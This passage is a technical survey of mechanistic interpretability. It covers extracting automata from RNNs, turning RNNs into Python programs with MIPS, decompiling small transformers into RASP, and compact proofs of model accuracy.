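Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, first build a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every prefix of every sample string. The tree accepts no strings outside the sample. They then merge two states if the network accepts or rejects both and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical directions). For the language made up of the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on, merging the state after "ab" with the start state creates a loop, which lets the automaton accept repetitions that weren't in the sample.

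With 300 sample strings, the method found the correct automaton for six of the seven Tomita languages every time. On the seventh it averaged 99.6% accuracy and found the exact automaton in three runs out of five, while k-means scored 57%. The results depend heavily on the similarity threshold. Lowering it to 0.5 for the ab language made the method merge too much, and the resulting automaton accepted only the empty string.

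Merrill and Tsilivis's most interesting result is that further training compressed the space of hidden states even after the networks had learned the task. All the networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two epochs, or passes through the training data. For the sixth Tomita language, a network had perfect accuracy after both 2 and 20 epochs, but extracting an automaton from the later version took far fewer sample strings. On the first six languages, the merged automata also tended to shrink as training continued, though their size sometimes jumped suddenly.

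Merrill and Tsilivis suggest an explanation but call it speculative. Their networks pass each hidden number through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Weights tend to grow during training, and larger weights push the hidden numbers toward those limits, so there are fewer distinct states.

Van Rossem and Saxe trained an RNN with 100 hidden units on the odd-or-even task, using every string of up to 10 bits, and extracted an automaton after each epoch. At first the automaton grew into a complete tree that fitted the training strings one by one. Around the time the training error reached zero, its states began to merge until it was finite. The error then fell at every string length at once, and the network handled strings of up to 10,000 bits.

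Their explanation starts from the fact that nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. Suppose two strings should lead to the same outputs from now on, and the network already gets one of them right. Moving the other's hidden state closer will then usually reduce the error. In a simplified mathematical model of this effect, two states merge only if they agree on all future outputs and if

C < N · G^(n−m).

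Here N is the number of possible continuations in the training data, G is the scale of the initial weights (below 1), m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network. So merging requires long enough strings, enough data and small enough initial weights. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the networks still fitted the training strings but scored only 50% on strings of 100 bits.

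Because short strings often fail to merge, the trained network's automaton has far more than the two states it needs. The standard minimisation algorithm reduces it to two, and the smaller automaton predicts every output correctly. But it omits the fact that the network has several different hidden states that all mean "even". This detail isn't needed to predict outputs, but it might matter to someone studying what information the network stores about its past inputs.

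These languages are tiny and free of noise. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, used real data, such as pairs of dictionary forms and inflected words. A transducer is an automaton that writes output as it reads. They clustered hidden states with k-means and split any cluster whose members had conflicting transitions. On inflection, their transducers beat older learning algorithms in 21 of 22 languages. They matched transducers that experts had built by hand for Tajik (93.8%) and Cebuano (86.5%), but fell far short for Tagalog, at 38% against 78%. The transducers were weaker at converting spelling to pronunciation, possibly because the right sound can depend on letters that the network hasn't read yet.

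Ginn and colleagues wanted to build accurate transducers rather than explain existing networks. They trained the RNN to behave more like an automaton, and they scored the transducers against the correct words rather than the network's outputs. Their success therefore suggests that people can train networks to be easy to summarise, but we can infer less from it about networks trained in the usual way.

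### From hidden states to a program

An exact table of states can still be clumsy. Counting to 1,000, for example, takes about a thousand states but only one line of code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns an RNN into a short Python program without human help. MIPS trains the networks itself, so it can choose ones that are easy to describe.

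MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. Five numbers set the size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of each of the small networks that compute f and g. MIPS tries larger sizes until one of five training runs scores 100% on 65,536 test samples, then searches back down for the smallest size that still works. Sixteen of the 62 tasks in the study needed only one number in the hidden state, while the hardest needed 81. The sizes often made sense given the task. For example, reporting the number from k steps earlier took k + 1 hidden numbers, exactly enough to hold the current number and the previous k.

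Even the smallest network usually has weights that look random, because many different sets of weights produce identical behaviour. Suppose the hidden state follows the rule h ← Wh + Vx and the output is Uh. For any invertible matrix A, someone can replace h with Ah and compensate by changing the weights to

W′ = AWA⁻¹, V′ = AV, U′ = UA⁻¹.

Different versions of a recurrent network can produce exactly the same outputs, and nothing in training favours the tidiest one. This symmetry is a serious obstacle to any code made of whole numbers.

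A recurrent network can be built to output the sum of the last two numbers it received. In its simplest form, the hidden state holds the current number and the previous one, and every weight is 0 or 1. The recurrent weights W have the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), the input weights V are (1, 0), and the output weights U are (1, 1). Rotating the hidden state by about 53 degrees turns the rows of W into (−0.48, −0.64) and (0.36, 0.48), V into (0.6, 0.8), and U into (−0.2, 1.4). The rotated network computes the same sums, but rounding its weights to the nearest whole numbers makes it output only the current number.

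MIPS therefore tries to undo such transformations before rounding. It first rescales the hidden states to make the later steps more stable. It then chooses A so that W is as close to diagonal as possible, a form called Jordan normal form, in which the hidden numbers interact as little as possible. Two more steps simplify how the input enters and remove unnecessary constants. Finally, MIPS rounds the weights that lie within 0.01 of a whole number and leaves the rest unchanged.

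Without these steps, the program for adding up the last five numbers has five variables that start at values such as 198 and 483, which it mixes together using more odd-looking constants at every time step. With them, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs give the same sums, but only the second is easy for a reader to understand.

### Finding bits and integers

MIPS next looks for a discrete code in the hidden states. On binary addition, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters, which two bits can encode. One bit is the output digit and the other is the carry.

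Nothing about the clusters determines which should be labelled 00, 01, 10 or 11. With b bits there are 2^b clusters and (2^b)! ways to label them, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. MIPS tries every labelling and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. All the labellings describe the same automaton, so the choice can make the program easier to read but doesn't affect its accuracy.

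For integers, the hidden states form a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched, slanted and shifted. MIPS has to find the grid even though many of its points never occur in the data. Michaud and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides all of them is 1.5. This gives

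{1.7, 3.2, 6.2, 7.7} = 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2.

The integer 3 is missing because no input in the sample produced it.

If one point moves from 6.2 to 6.3, the gaps become 1.5, 3.1 and 1.4, and the largest number that divides them all is 0.1. The codes change from 1, 2, 4 and 5 to 15, 30, 61 and 75. They still reproduce all four points exactly, but there is no longer a simple formula for getting from one code to the next.

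To cope with noise, MIPS ignores small remainders when it looks for a common divisor. It tries many tolerances and many subsets of the points, then keeps the lattice with the shortest description. The description length is the sum of log(1 + k²) for each integer k and log(1 + (e/0.0001)²) for each reconstruction error e. With base-2 logarithms, the altered points take about 32 bits to describe with the original lattice and 42 with the lattice with a spacing of 0.1, so the correct lattice still has the shorter description. But if 3.2 also moves to 3.3, a lattice with a spacing of 0.2 fits all four points exactly and takes 34 bits, while the original takes 52, so two errors of 0.1 in four points are enough to give the wrong integers a shorter description.

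Once the hidden states have codes, f and g become lookup tables. In the last step, MIPS looks for formulas that reproduce these tables. For bits, it writes out several correct logical formulas and picks the shortest. For integers, it uses a linear formula if one works, and otherwise tries every expression of up to six symbols built from a few operations such as addition, absolute value and remainder.

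For binary addition, this produced the method taught in school. If c and d are the incoming digits, the output digit is 1 when an odd number of c, d and the carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 when at least two of them are. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a program verification tool, to prove that the code correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof covers the program but not the network, whose hidden values lie near the four cluster centres rather than exactly on them. The network could therefore still make errors on strings longer than those tested.

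### Which tasks MIPS solved

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model when the researchers ran the comparison in January 2024, solved 30 from examples alone. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date. The researchers also removed tasks from the benchmark if the RNNs failed to learn them, so MIPS's score does not count those failures.

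In the journal version of the paper, Michaud and colleagues list which part of MIPS was responsible for each task. The successes are spread very unevenly across these parts.

| Formula the task needs | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 |
| Logical (bits) | 15 | 10 |
| Nonlinear, found by search | 27 | 5 |
| Outside what MIPS can handle | 2 | 0 |

Many of the linear tasks are very simple, such as repeating an earlier number or adding up the last few. MIPS could add in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7. It could keep a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It also failed to find the smallest or largest number so far, recognise perfect squares or check whether parentheses balance.

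The six-symbol limit probably explains some of these failures. In base-3 addition, each output digit is the sum of two digits and a carry, modulo 3, which takes seven symbols to write. But a running total modulo 4 needs no more symbols than one modulo 3, so something else must have caused that failure.

Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. In the first, the network is nearly a finite automaton, but noise or nonlinearity puts a few wrong integers in the lookup table. This happened when the task was subtracting the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. A person reading the table can guess the rule and ignore the mistakes, but MIPS looks for a formula that fits every entry and finds none. The researchers think better training and more tolerant lattice detection would fix many of these cases, because several only narrowly failed.

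The second cause is harder to fix. Some networks use a hidden number as a continuous quantity, as in the earlier example that compared 1s with 0s. Rounding such a state to a few values erases small differences that may matter many steps later. MIPS failed for this reason on the tasks of reporting the most common integer so far. Michaud and colleagues propose adding ordinary decimal variables to the programs. That would keep the information, but the program would have to specify the precision of each variable, and small errors could again build up over time.

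*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to RNNs whose input symbols come from very large or infinite sets. (The lattices in its title are a different mathematical object from the grids MIPS looks for.) Transformers are harder to describe as automata because they have no single hidden state that one rule updates at every step. Van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging in the hidden states of a small transformer, although its attention patterns did seem to merge. In *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (2024), Adriaensen and Maene adapted L* to transformers trained on simple languages. They extracted automata, but also found that some transformers misread the tokens that determine the state.

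## Turning small transformers into short symbolic programs

A transformer handles every position at once in a fixed number of layers, so a program that describes it needs different basic operations from an automaton. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language made of operations suited to transformers.

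### The operations of RASP

Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence as long as the input. Elementwise operations change each entry separately, as an MLP does. A program moves information between positions with two operations that imitate attention. *Select* compares positions and marks the pairs that meet some condition. For each position, *aggregate* then averages the values at the positions paired with it. For example, if select pairs each position with itself and all earlier ones, aggregating the values 10, 20 and 30 gives 10, 15 and 20. A program can reverse a word by selecting, for each position, the one equally far from the other end and copying the letter from it.

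RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer can't repeat its layers. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Getting a program out of a trained transformer is harder, since nothing in ordinary training makes the weights resemble compiled code. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoided the problem by training a modified transformer designed to be convertible into a program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with ordinary transformers, though only small ones with one to four layers.

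### Short programs and long inputs

The main reason to expect short programs inside ordinary transformers was length generalisation, the ability to do well on inputs longer than any seen in training. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers, and it was nearly perfect on sequences of 100. On other tasks, such as addition, transformers usually fail as soon as the inputs are longer than those in training.

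Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution is simple to write in a restricted version of RASP, and the training data rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. They suggested that this is because transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP program that fits their training data, a version of the minimum description length principle. They presented the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour, and did not claim that a trained network's weights resemble the program.

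Later work made the prediction more precise with C-RASP, a variant of RASP built on counting. According to *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), transformers provably generalise to longer inputs, under a formal model of training, on any task that has a program in an extended C-RASP. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that this idealised model assumes transformers trained on longer and longer inputs all converge on the same algorithm. The predictions have still held up well in experiments. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 if the language had a C-RASP program, and got steadily worse with length if it didn't.

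These results concern programs that exist for a task. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether trained networks actually run them.

### An exact translation that nobody can read

The method first rewrites the whole network in a dialect of RASP called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). D-RASP's aggregate operation takes weighted averages, as real attention does, whereas the original RASP gives every selected position equal weight.

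A D-RASP program starts with two variables, which record the token and the position of each entry. The network multiplies these by its embedding tables, E and P, and adds the results. If tᵢ and pᵢ stand for the token and position of entry i, an attention head with weights W scores entry j, as seen from entry i, by computing

(E tᵢ + P pᵢ)ᵀ W (E tⱼ + P pⱼ).

Multiplying this out gives four terms, which compare token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The first term uses the table EᵀWE, which has one row and one column per token. Each entry measures how strongly one token attends to another, so a person can read the table without knowing the network's hidden dimensions. Because the multiplication sums over those dimensions, the program's length doesn't depend on the network's width.

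The program's length depends on the model's depth. Each comparison takes one line, and each head produces new variables that the next layer's heads have to compare with all the others. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with every layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers, and the number of comparisons grows as the square of the number of variables. A one-layer model translates into 56 lines and a four-layer model into 16,201,616. The four-layer model has roughly 3 million weights if it follows GPT-2's usual proportions, so its program has about five lines per weight. By the same formula, GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

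(These counts give each MLP a separate function for each of its inputs, which is only an approximation. Without that step, the formula gives 38 and 331,700 lines.)

Layer norm divides by the spread of its inputs, which would keep the terms from separating, so the method replaces that spread with a constant. The translation is exact if this replacement doesn't change the network's outputs. Otherwise, the program no longer describes the original network.

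### From millions of lines to three

In the second step, the researchers remove what the network doesn't need, without ever writing out the long program. They first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then the separate paths through the parts that remain, and then individual comparisons of tokens and positions. Each connection has an adjustable gate that can replace its signal with a learned constant. The researchers train the gates to minimise the KL divergence from the original network's predictions plus a penalty for every connection kept.

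Next, the method tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with primitives from a small library. One primitive is a table with large values only on its diagonal, which means "the same token". Another turns the largest number in a list into 1 and the rest into 0.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of test inputs, and they keep the shortest program that does. An input matches only if the program and the network have the same top prediction at every position that counts, so one wrong token in a long copied string makes the whole input a mismatch.

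One of their tasks was to find the most frequent letter in a string. With the variables renamed, the extracted program is:

```
shares = aggregate(token)
scores = project(shares, same token)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

Suppose the string is "o b r o", with a marker at the start and a separator at the end. The network produces its answer at the separator, where it can attend to all six tokens. The first line averages them with equal weights, which gives "o" a share of 2/6 and every other token 1/6. The second line multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000 and ignores the start marker and the separator, so "o" scores about 3,333 while "b" and "r" each score about 1,667. The third line converts the scores into probabilities and assigns practically all the probability to "o".

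Both the 56-line and the 16-million-line translations shrank to these three lines. The researchers also trained the one-layer model ten times from different random starting points. Pruning left seven different diagrams of connected parts, but all ten models yielded the same program. So the program captures something the networks share that the diagrams obscure.

The program doesn't preserve everything about the networks' predictions. Because of the factor of 10,000, it gives one letter a probability close to 1 even when that letter leads by a single occurrence. The network may give that letter a lower probability, and match accuracy would not reflect the difference.

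Another program copies a string in which no token repeats. Given 1 3 4 2, it first labels each position with the token before it. To continue the copy after writing 3, it looks for the position labeled 3, finds the 4, and writes that. After the last token, the only match is the separator, which the program cannot output, so a small built-in preference for the end marker stops the copy. Researchers had already found this mechanism, known as an induction head, in language models. The program also shows why repeated tokens cause trouble. In 1 3 1 4, both 3 and 4 are labeled 1, so the label doesn't determine which token to write after a 1.

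### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They tried different model sizes and settings for each task. The table shows how many tasks had a model that generalised and how many of those models they could decompile.

| | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
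| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying strings with repeated tokens, adding binary numbers, and parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even). Of the 31 models the paper lists for the algorithmic tasks, the method worked on all 13 that generalised and none of the other 18, although ten of those 18 were saved before training finished.

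Results from a further 80 models, ten for each of the eight successful tasks, showed that the link between length generalisation and short programs is strong but not exact. Two models that had to find the majority in three interleaved strings were decompiled although they did not generalise. Three that copied strings without repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens generalised but could not be decompiled.

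Networks that do equally well may also run different programs. On the task of copying strings without repeated pairs, a model saved at step 3,300 matched pairs using attention alone. With more training, its accuracy barely changed, but an MLP began combining three neighbouring tokens into one joint code. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) created such differences deliberately. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its entries.

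### What the short programs leave out

The requirement to match 90% of inputs applies to the pruned program, before the primitives are added. In two of the 22 programs the paper prints, adding the primitives lowered the match to 80% and 86%. The average match over all the programs was 95%.

The library of primitives replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the tables that produce output scores, and 19% of the MLP functions. For the rest, the reader has to work out the rule from a heat map or a chart of sample inputs and outputs. This is sometimes easy, as in the sorting program, where a table gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one and an MLP then picks the largest share.

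But counting lines can make a program look simpler than it is. The program for one network that had learned to accept strings with an even number of a's has five lines. It finds the position of the start marker, then passes that and the current position to an MLP function that determines whether the string may end. That function performs nearly all the computation, and no primitive replaced it. A fair description length would include the function's contents, as well as the primitives and the rules of D-RASP.

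Some of the agreement with the network also comes from refitting. The method learns the constants that replace pruned signals and layer norm's spread, and it trains new functions when it splits an MLP. Where no primitive fits a table, it adjusts the table to perform well on the task while keeping agreement with the network above a minimum. This could bring the program closer to the correct algorithm than the network itself is. The program is still better evidence of the network's mechanism than one fitted only to the network's outputs, because its lines come from particular heads and MLPs whose removal would change the predictions.

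A match on inputs of up to 150 tokens also doesn't guarantee a match on longer inputs. Programs that use positions rely on tables of limited size. For one language of nested brackets, the program gives opening and closing brackets unequal weights. It made no errors on inputs of up to 150 tokens, but Huang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such imbalances can cause errors when input length is unlimited.

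### When the search finds no short program

Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks they could not decompile rely on more entangled mechanisms that don't resemble programs. They regard these failures as a finding about transformers, not a defect of the method, but their own results show why that inference is risky.

The method could not decompile five formal-language networks that scored 100% at every tested length. One of them recognised brackets nested up to three deep. For nesting up to four deep, the method had found a four-line program that allows another opening bracket as long as fewer than four are unclosed. Changing that limit to three gives an equally short program for the three-deep task. The method failed because it couldn't replace layer norm with a constant in the three-deep network, which may compute the same rule in a way that D-RASP doesn't allow.

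Another of the five had to accept strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. A two-state automaton can do this, but no C-RASP program can do it for strings of every length, so the failure here agrees with the theory. The network's perfect score is surprising, and Huang and colleagues think their test strings may have been too easy.

The test is harder for networks that fail on long inputs, because a matching program has to reproduce their mistakes too. The researchers checked this with six models that were at least 99.4% accurate on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on inputs longer than 100. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, three of the six could be decompiled. For the other three, the match stayed near zero once layer norm was replaced. The programs for the three decompiled models couldn't explain why those models failed on longer inputs,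 because the programs no longer matched them there.

Most of the failed models still needed a large share of their connections when pruned with their original layer norm intact. This supports the idea that their mechanisms are entangled, at least when described in terms of heads and MLPs. The same computation might still have a short description in a different language, and no search can rule that out in general. The experiments show only that this method finds short programs much more often in networks that generalise.

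### Whole language models

Huang and colleagues trained each network on a single task. They think it unlikely that anyone could express a whole language model as a simple RASP program, because its training data covers so much, including grammar and facts about the world. Weiss and colleagues similarly said in 2021 that they did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP.

In slides presenting the work, Huang and colleagues add that language models may still contain short subprograms for particular tasks. Induction heads are the best evidence so far, since they do the same thing as the extracted copying program. Testing the idea more widely would require separating one subprogram from everything else the model does with the same weights, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work.

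## Proving a small model's accuracy from a compact account of its weights

Huang and colleagues checked their extracted programs only on sample inputs, so the programs could still fail on others. Michaud and colleagues proved one of their programs correct, but the proof didn't cover the network it came from. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved statements about the networks themselves. They reasoned that someone who understands how a model works should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, or one that guarantees an accuracy closer to the model's true accuracy.

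### What counts as a short proof

Anyone can prove a model's accuracy on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact figure and requires no understanding of the model, but it takes a very long time. Running the model on only half the inputs cannot prove an accuracy above 50%, because the model might fail on all the others. An explanation of the model is useful if it lets us prove a higher accuracy with the same amount of computation, or the same accuracy with less.

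Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that calculates a certified accuracy from a model's weights. The second is a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights, the certified accuracy never exceeds the true accuracy. A mistaken explanation of the model can therefore make the certified accuracy too low but never too high.

The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They leave out the time they spent studying the model. They also leave out the general argument, reasoning that a model's weights take up much more space than any reasonable argument. That claim is doubtful for models as small as theirs, although they only had to write the argument once for all of them.

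Gross told Filan (2025), in the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the compact-proof method compresses the record of running the network on every input, not the network itself. This differs from the compression in minimum description length. An explanation can have more parts than the network and still shorten the proof, as long as only a few of those parts matter for any one input.

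Testing the model on a random sample takes much less computation and gives a good estimate of average accuracy, but it can miss rare failures. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) proves a related limit for a simplified type of transformer. Some functions need only a manageable number of labelled examples to certify. With one more attention head and slightly more width, certifying the same function can take exponentially many examples, because the larger architecture can compute so many functions that are almost the same.

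### How the model finds the largest number

The models in the main experiment read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They are very simple transformers with one layer, one attention head, no MLP, no layer norm and about 8,300 weights each. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, using less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Average accuracy over all the inputs was 99.92%.

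The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. For the input 10, 40, 20, 30, practically all the attention goes to the 40. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which rarely matters because the largest of four random numbers is almost never that small.

Two other parts of the model have little effect. One is the information about each number's position. Setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The other is the direct path, through which the last number in the input affects the output without going through the attention head.

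The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table. The model answers at the last position, so the table has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that could receive attention. The rows are almost identical, so the table is nearly rank one: multiplying one column of numbers by one row nearly reproduces it. Any table is a sum of rank-one pieces, and its singular values give their sizes. The largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13, so the first piece accounts for at least 99.99% of the table's squared size. Describing that piece takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096.

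### Assuming the worst about everything else

The usual replacement values in an ablation, such as zero or an average, are not good enough for a proof, because some other value might do more damage. Gross and colleagues instead give each unexplained part the most damaging value it could take, and check whether the model would still be right. They call this pessimal ablation. (Other researchers search for damaging ablations by optimisation, but a search can miss the worst one.)

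The cubic proof, named for how its computation grows with the size of the vocabulary, requires very little understanding of the model. Take the input 12, 31, 50, 7, where the answer is 50. The attention head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 31 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. If the model is right on all the simplified versions of this input, such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 31, 31, 50, 7, it must be right on the original too. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, of which there are at most 64³, or about 262,000. The certified accuracy averages 95.3%. Most of the shortfall comes from inputs that the model gets right but the proof can't certify, because the calculation cannot rule out a failure on some simplified or reordered version.

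A sub-cubic proof must take less computation than checking every combination of three numbers, so it treats many combinations as a group. Suppose the largest number is 50 and the others are all 46 or less. The researchers assume that the others draw as much attention as 46 would and push the output toward a wrong answer as strongly as the most harmful number in that range, which might be 3. No single number does both, so the assumption is worse than any case that can occur. They also count an input as a failure if another number is too close to the largest, which rules out about 6.9% of inputs for the model they studied most closely. The certified accuracy falls to 70.2%.

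Some of this loss comes from taking the worst case of each term separately. Suppose one term adds *y* to the model's margin and another subtracts it, where *y* can be anything from 0 to 10. The two always cancel, but their separate worst cases are 0 (at *y* = 0) and −10 (at *y* = 10), which add up to −10. The researchers reduce such losses by moving the average effect of a shared variable from one term to the other before they take worst cases. Without this step, the same proof certifies an accuracy of only 34.9%.

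### Proof length and unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues also wanted to measure how much understanding goes into a proof. They use its unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of free values that the calculation still has to check case by case if the structure described by the explanation is correct. Brute force treats the model as an arbitrary table with 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ (about a billion) free values. This is far more than the model's 8,300 weights, because brute force ignores the fact that those weights generate all the scores. The cubic proof splits the model into three 64-by-64 tables and two much smaller ones, with roughly 12,800 values in total.

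The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 models for nine of them, with operations and dimensions rounded to the nearest power of two. The low-rank strategies describe a matrix by its leading components and bound the rest without computing it fully.

| Strategy | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
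| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, no averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Low-rank attention, singular values only | 2²² | 28.4% | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank direct path, singular values only | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |
| Both low-rank, singular values only | 2²² | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

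Going from brute force to the cubic proof makes the calculation about 4 million times shorter and lowers the provable accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step makes the calculation only 16 times shorter and lowers the provable accuracy by another 25 points.

The low-rank strategies save no further computation at this model size. In a larger model, they would need less computation for the attention scores and the direct path, but they would still have to calculate the full table that governs copying. The researchers found no compact account of how the model copies, and they couldn't shorten that part of the proof.

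A certified accuracy of 0.0003% amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. These are probably inputs that repeat one number four times, so the attention head can't attend to a wrong number.

The cubic proof also works on longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and certified an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

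### Why small errors compound

The rank-one summary of the attention table is almost perfect, but the small remainder is very hard to handle. The table is the product of four matrices. Two encode the numbers that the head compares, and the other two hold the head's weights for comparing them. Multiplying all four takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large, so the shortest proofs avoid it. The researchers split off the leading pieces of each matrix and calculate their contribution exactly. This leaves a product of four matrices that look like random noise.

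The proof then needs a limit on how much this remainder could change the difference between two attention scores. On the next table's scale, raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score.

| Method | Largest possible change | Equivalent difference between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them, then use the largest singular value | 11.8 | 1.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 46.8 | 6.7 |
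| Go through the matrices in turn, taking worst cases | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,670 | 380 |

The figure of 97 comes from a single model, and the others are averages. The actual remainder is usually too small to make the head attend more to 49 than to 50, but the last method cannot rule out a remainder large enough to make it attend more to 0 than to 63.

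An invented example shows where the gap comes from. If we multiply four 32-by-32 matrices whose entries are all +1 or −1, each entry of the product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each +1 or −1. If the signs are random, most terms cancel and the sum typically has a magnitude of around 181. Without any information about the signs, a bound has to allow for a magnitude of 32,768. Each further matrix multiplies the typical magnitude by about 5.7 and the worst case by 32.

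Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors in a network cancel, in which case only the full calculation can confirm that they do. The remainder they studied was not entirely random. In one model its largest effect was 1.85, four standard deviations above the figure of about 1.31 for random matrices with similar entries. The errors were bigger for larger numbers, possibly because a large maximum tends to have a bigger lead over the other numbers, so noise there does less harm.

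### Poor understanding or pessimistic accounting

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, using the certified accuracy to measure the explanation's accuracy and the proof's length to measure its simplicity. This works only if a low certified accuracy means the explanation is poor, which isn't always the case. Two of the low-rank strategies in the first table give the same account of the direct path and take about the same number of operations, but one certifies an accuracy of 63.3% and the other almost none. They differ only in the inequality that the researchers used to bound the error.

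There is also evidence that understanding a model matters, because more faithful summaries seem to give tighter bounds on its accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared models under the same type of proof, which kept proof length roughly fixed, and found that certified accuracy was higher when the attention table was closer to rank one. The trend was clearest for proofs that used singular values to bound the attention error. In those proofs, an increase of 100 in the ratio of the first singular value to the second went with a gain of about two percentage points in certified accuracy, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation. The comparison covers only one kind of faithfulness, in one table of one small model.

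Across different types of proof, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding of the model certify lower accuracy. They are also shorter, so they discard more information. Certified accuracies can therefore be compared fairly only between proofs of similar length.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) provide a better test in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. They used their explanation of these networks to construct a proof of accuracy that took 0.75 seconds to run, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. The proven lower bound on accuracy was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others.

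The researchers then examined the weights and found that 45 of the networks didn't fit the explanation. Some lacked terms that it requires. The 55 that did fit had an average certified accuracy of 91.7%. Since the average across all 100 was 50.4%, the other 45 must have averaged close to zero. Most of the failures therefore came from real gaps in understanding. The researchers looked for these gaps after seeing which proofs had failed, but networks with one of the defects also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that they had learned something different. Pessimistic accounting may explain some of the other failures, since about ten networks seemed to fit the explanation but had a certified accuracy below 95%.

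Wu and colleagues also built a proof from an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, according to which each neuron responds identically to certain groups of rearrangements. The proof's lower bound on accuracy was 0% for every network. They don't conclude that the earlier explanation is worthless, because its observations about single neurons are largely correct and their own worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound only weak evidence against it.

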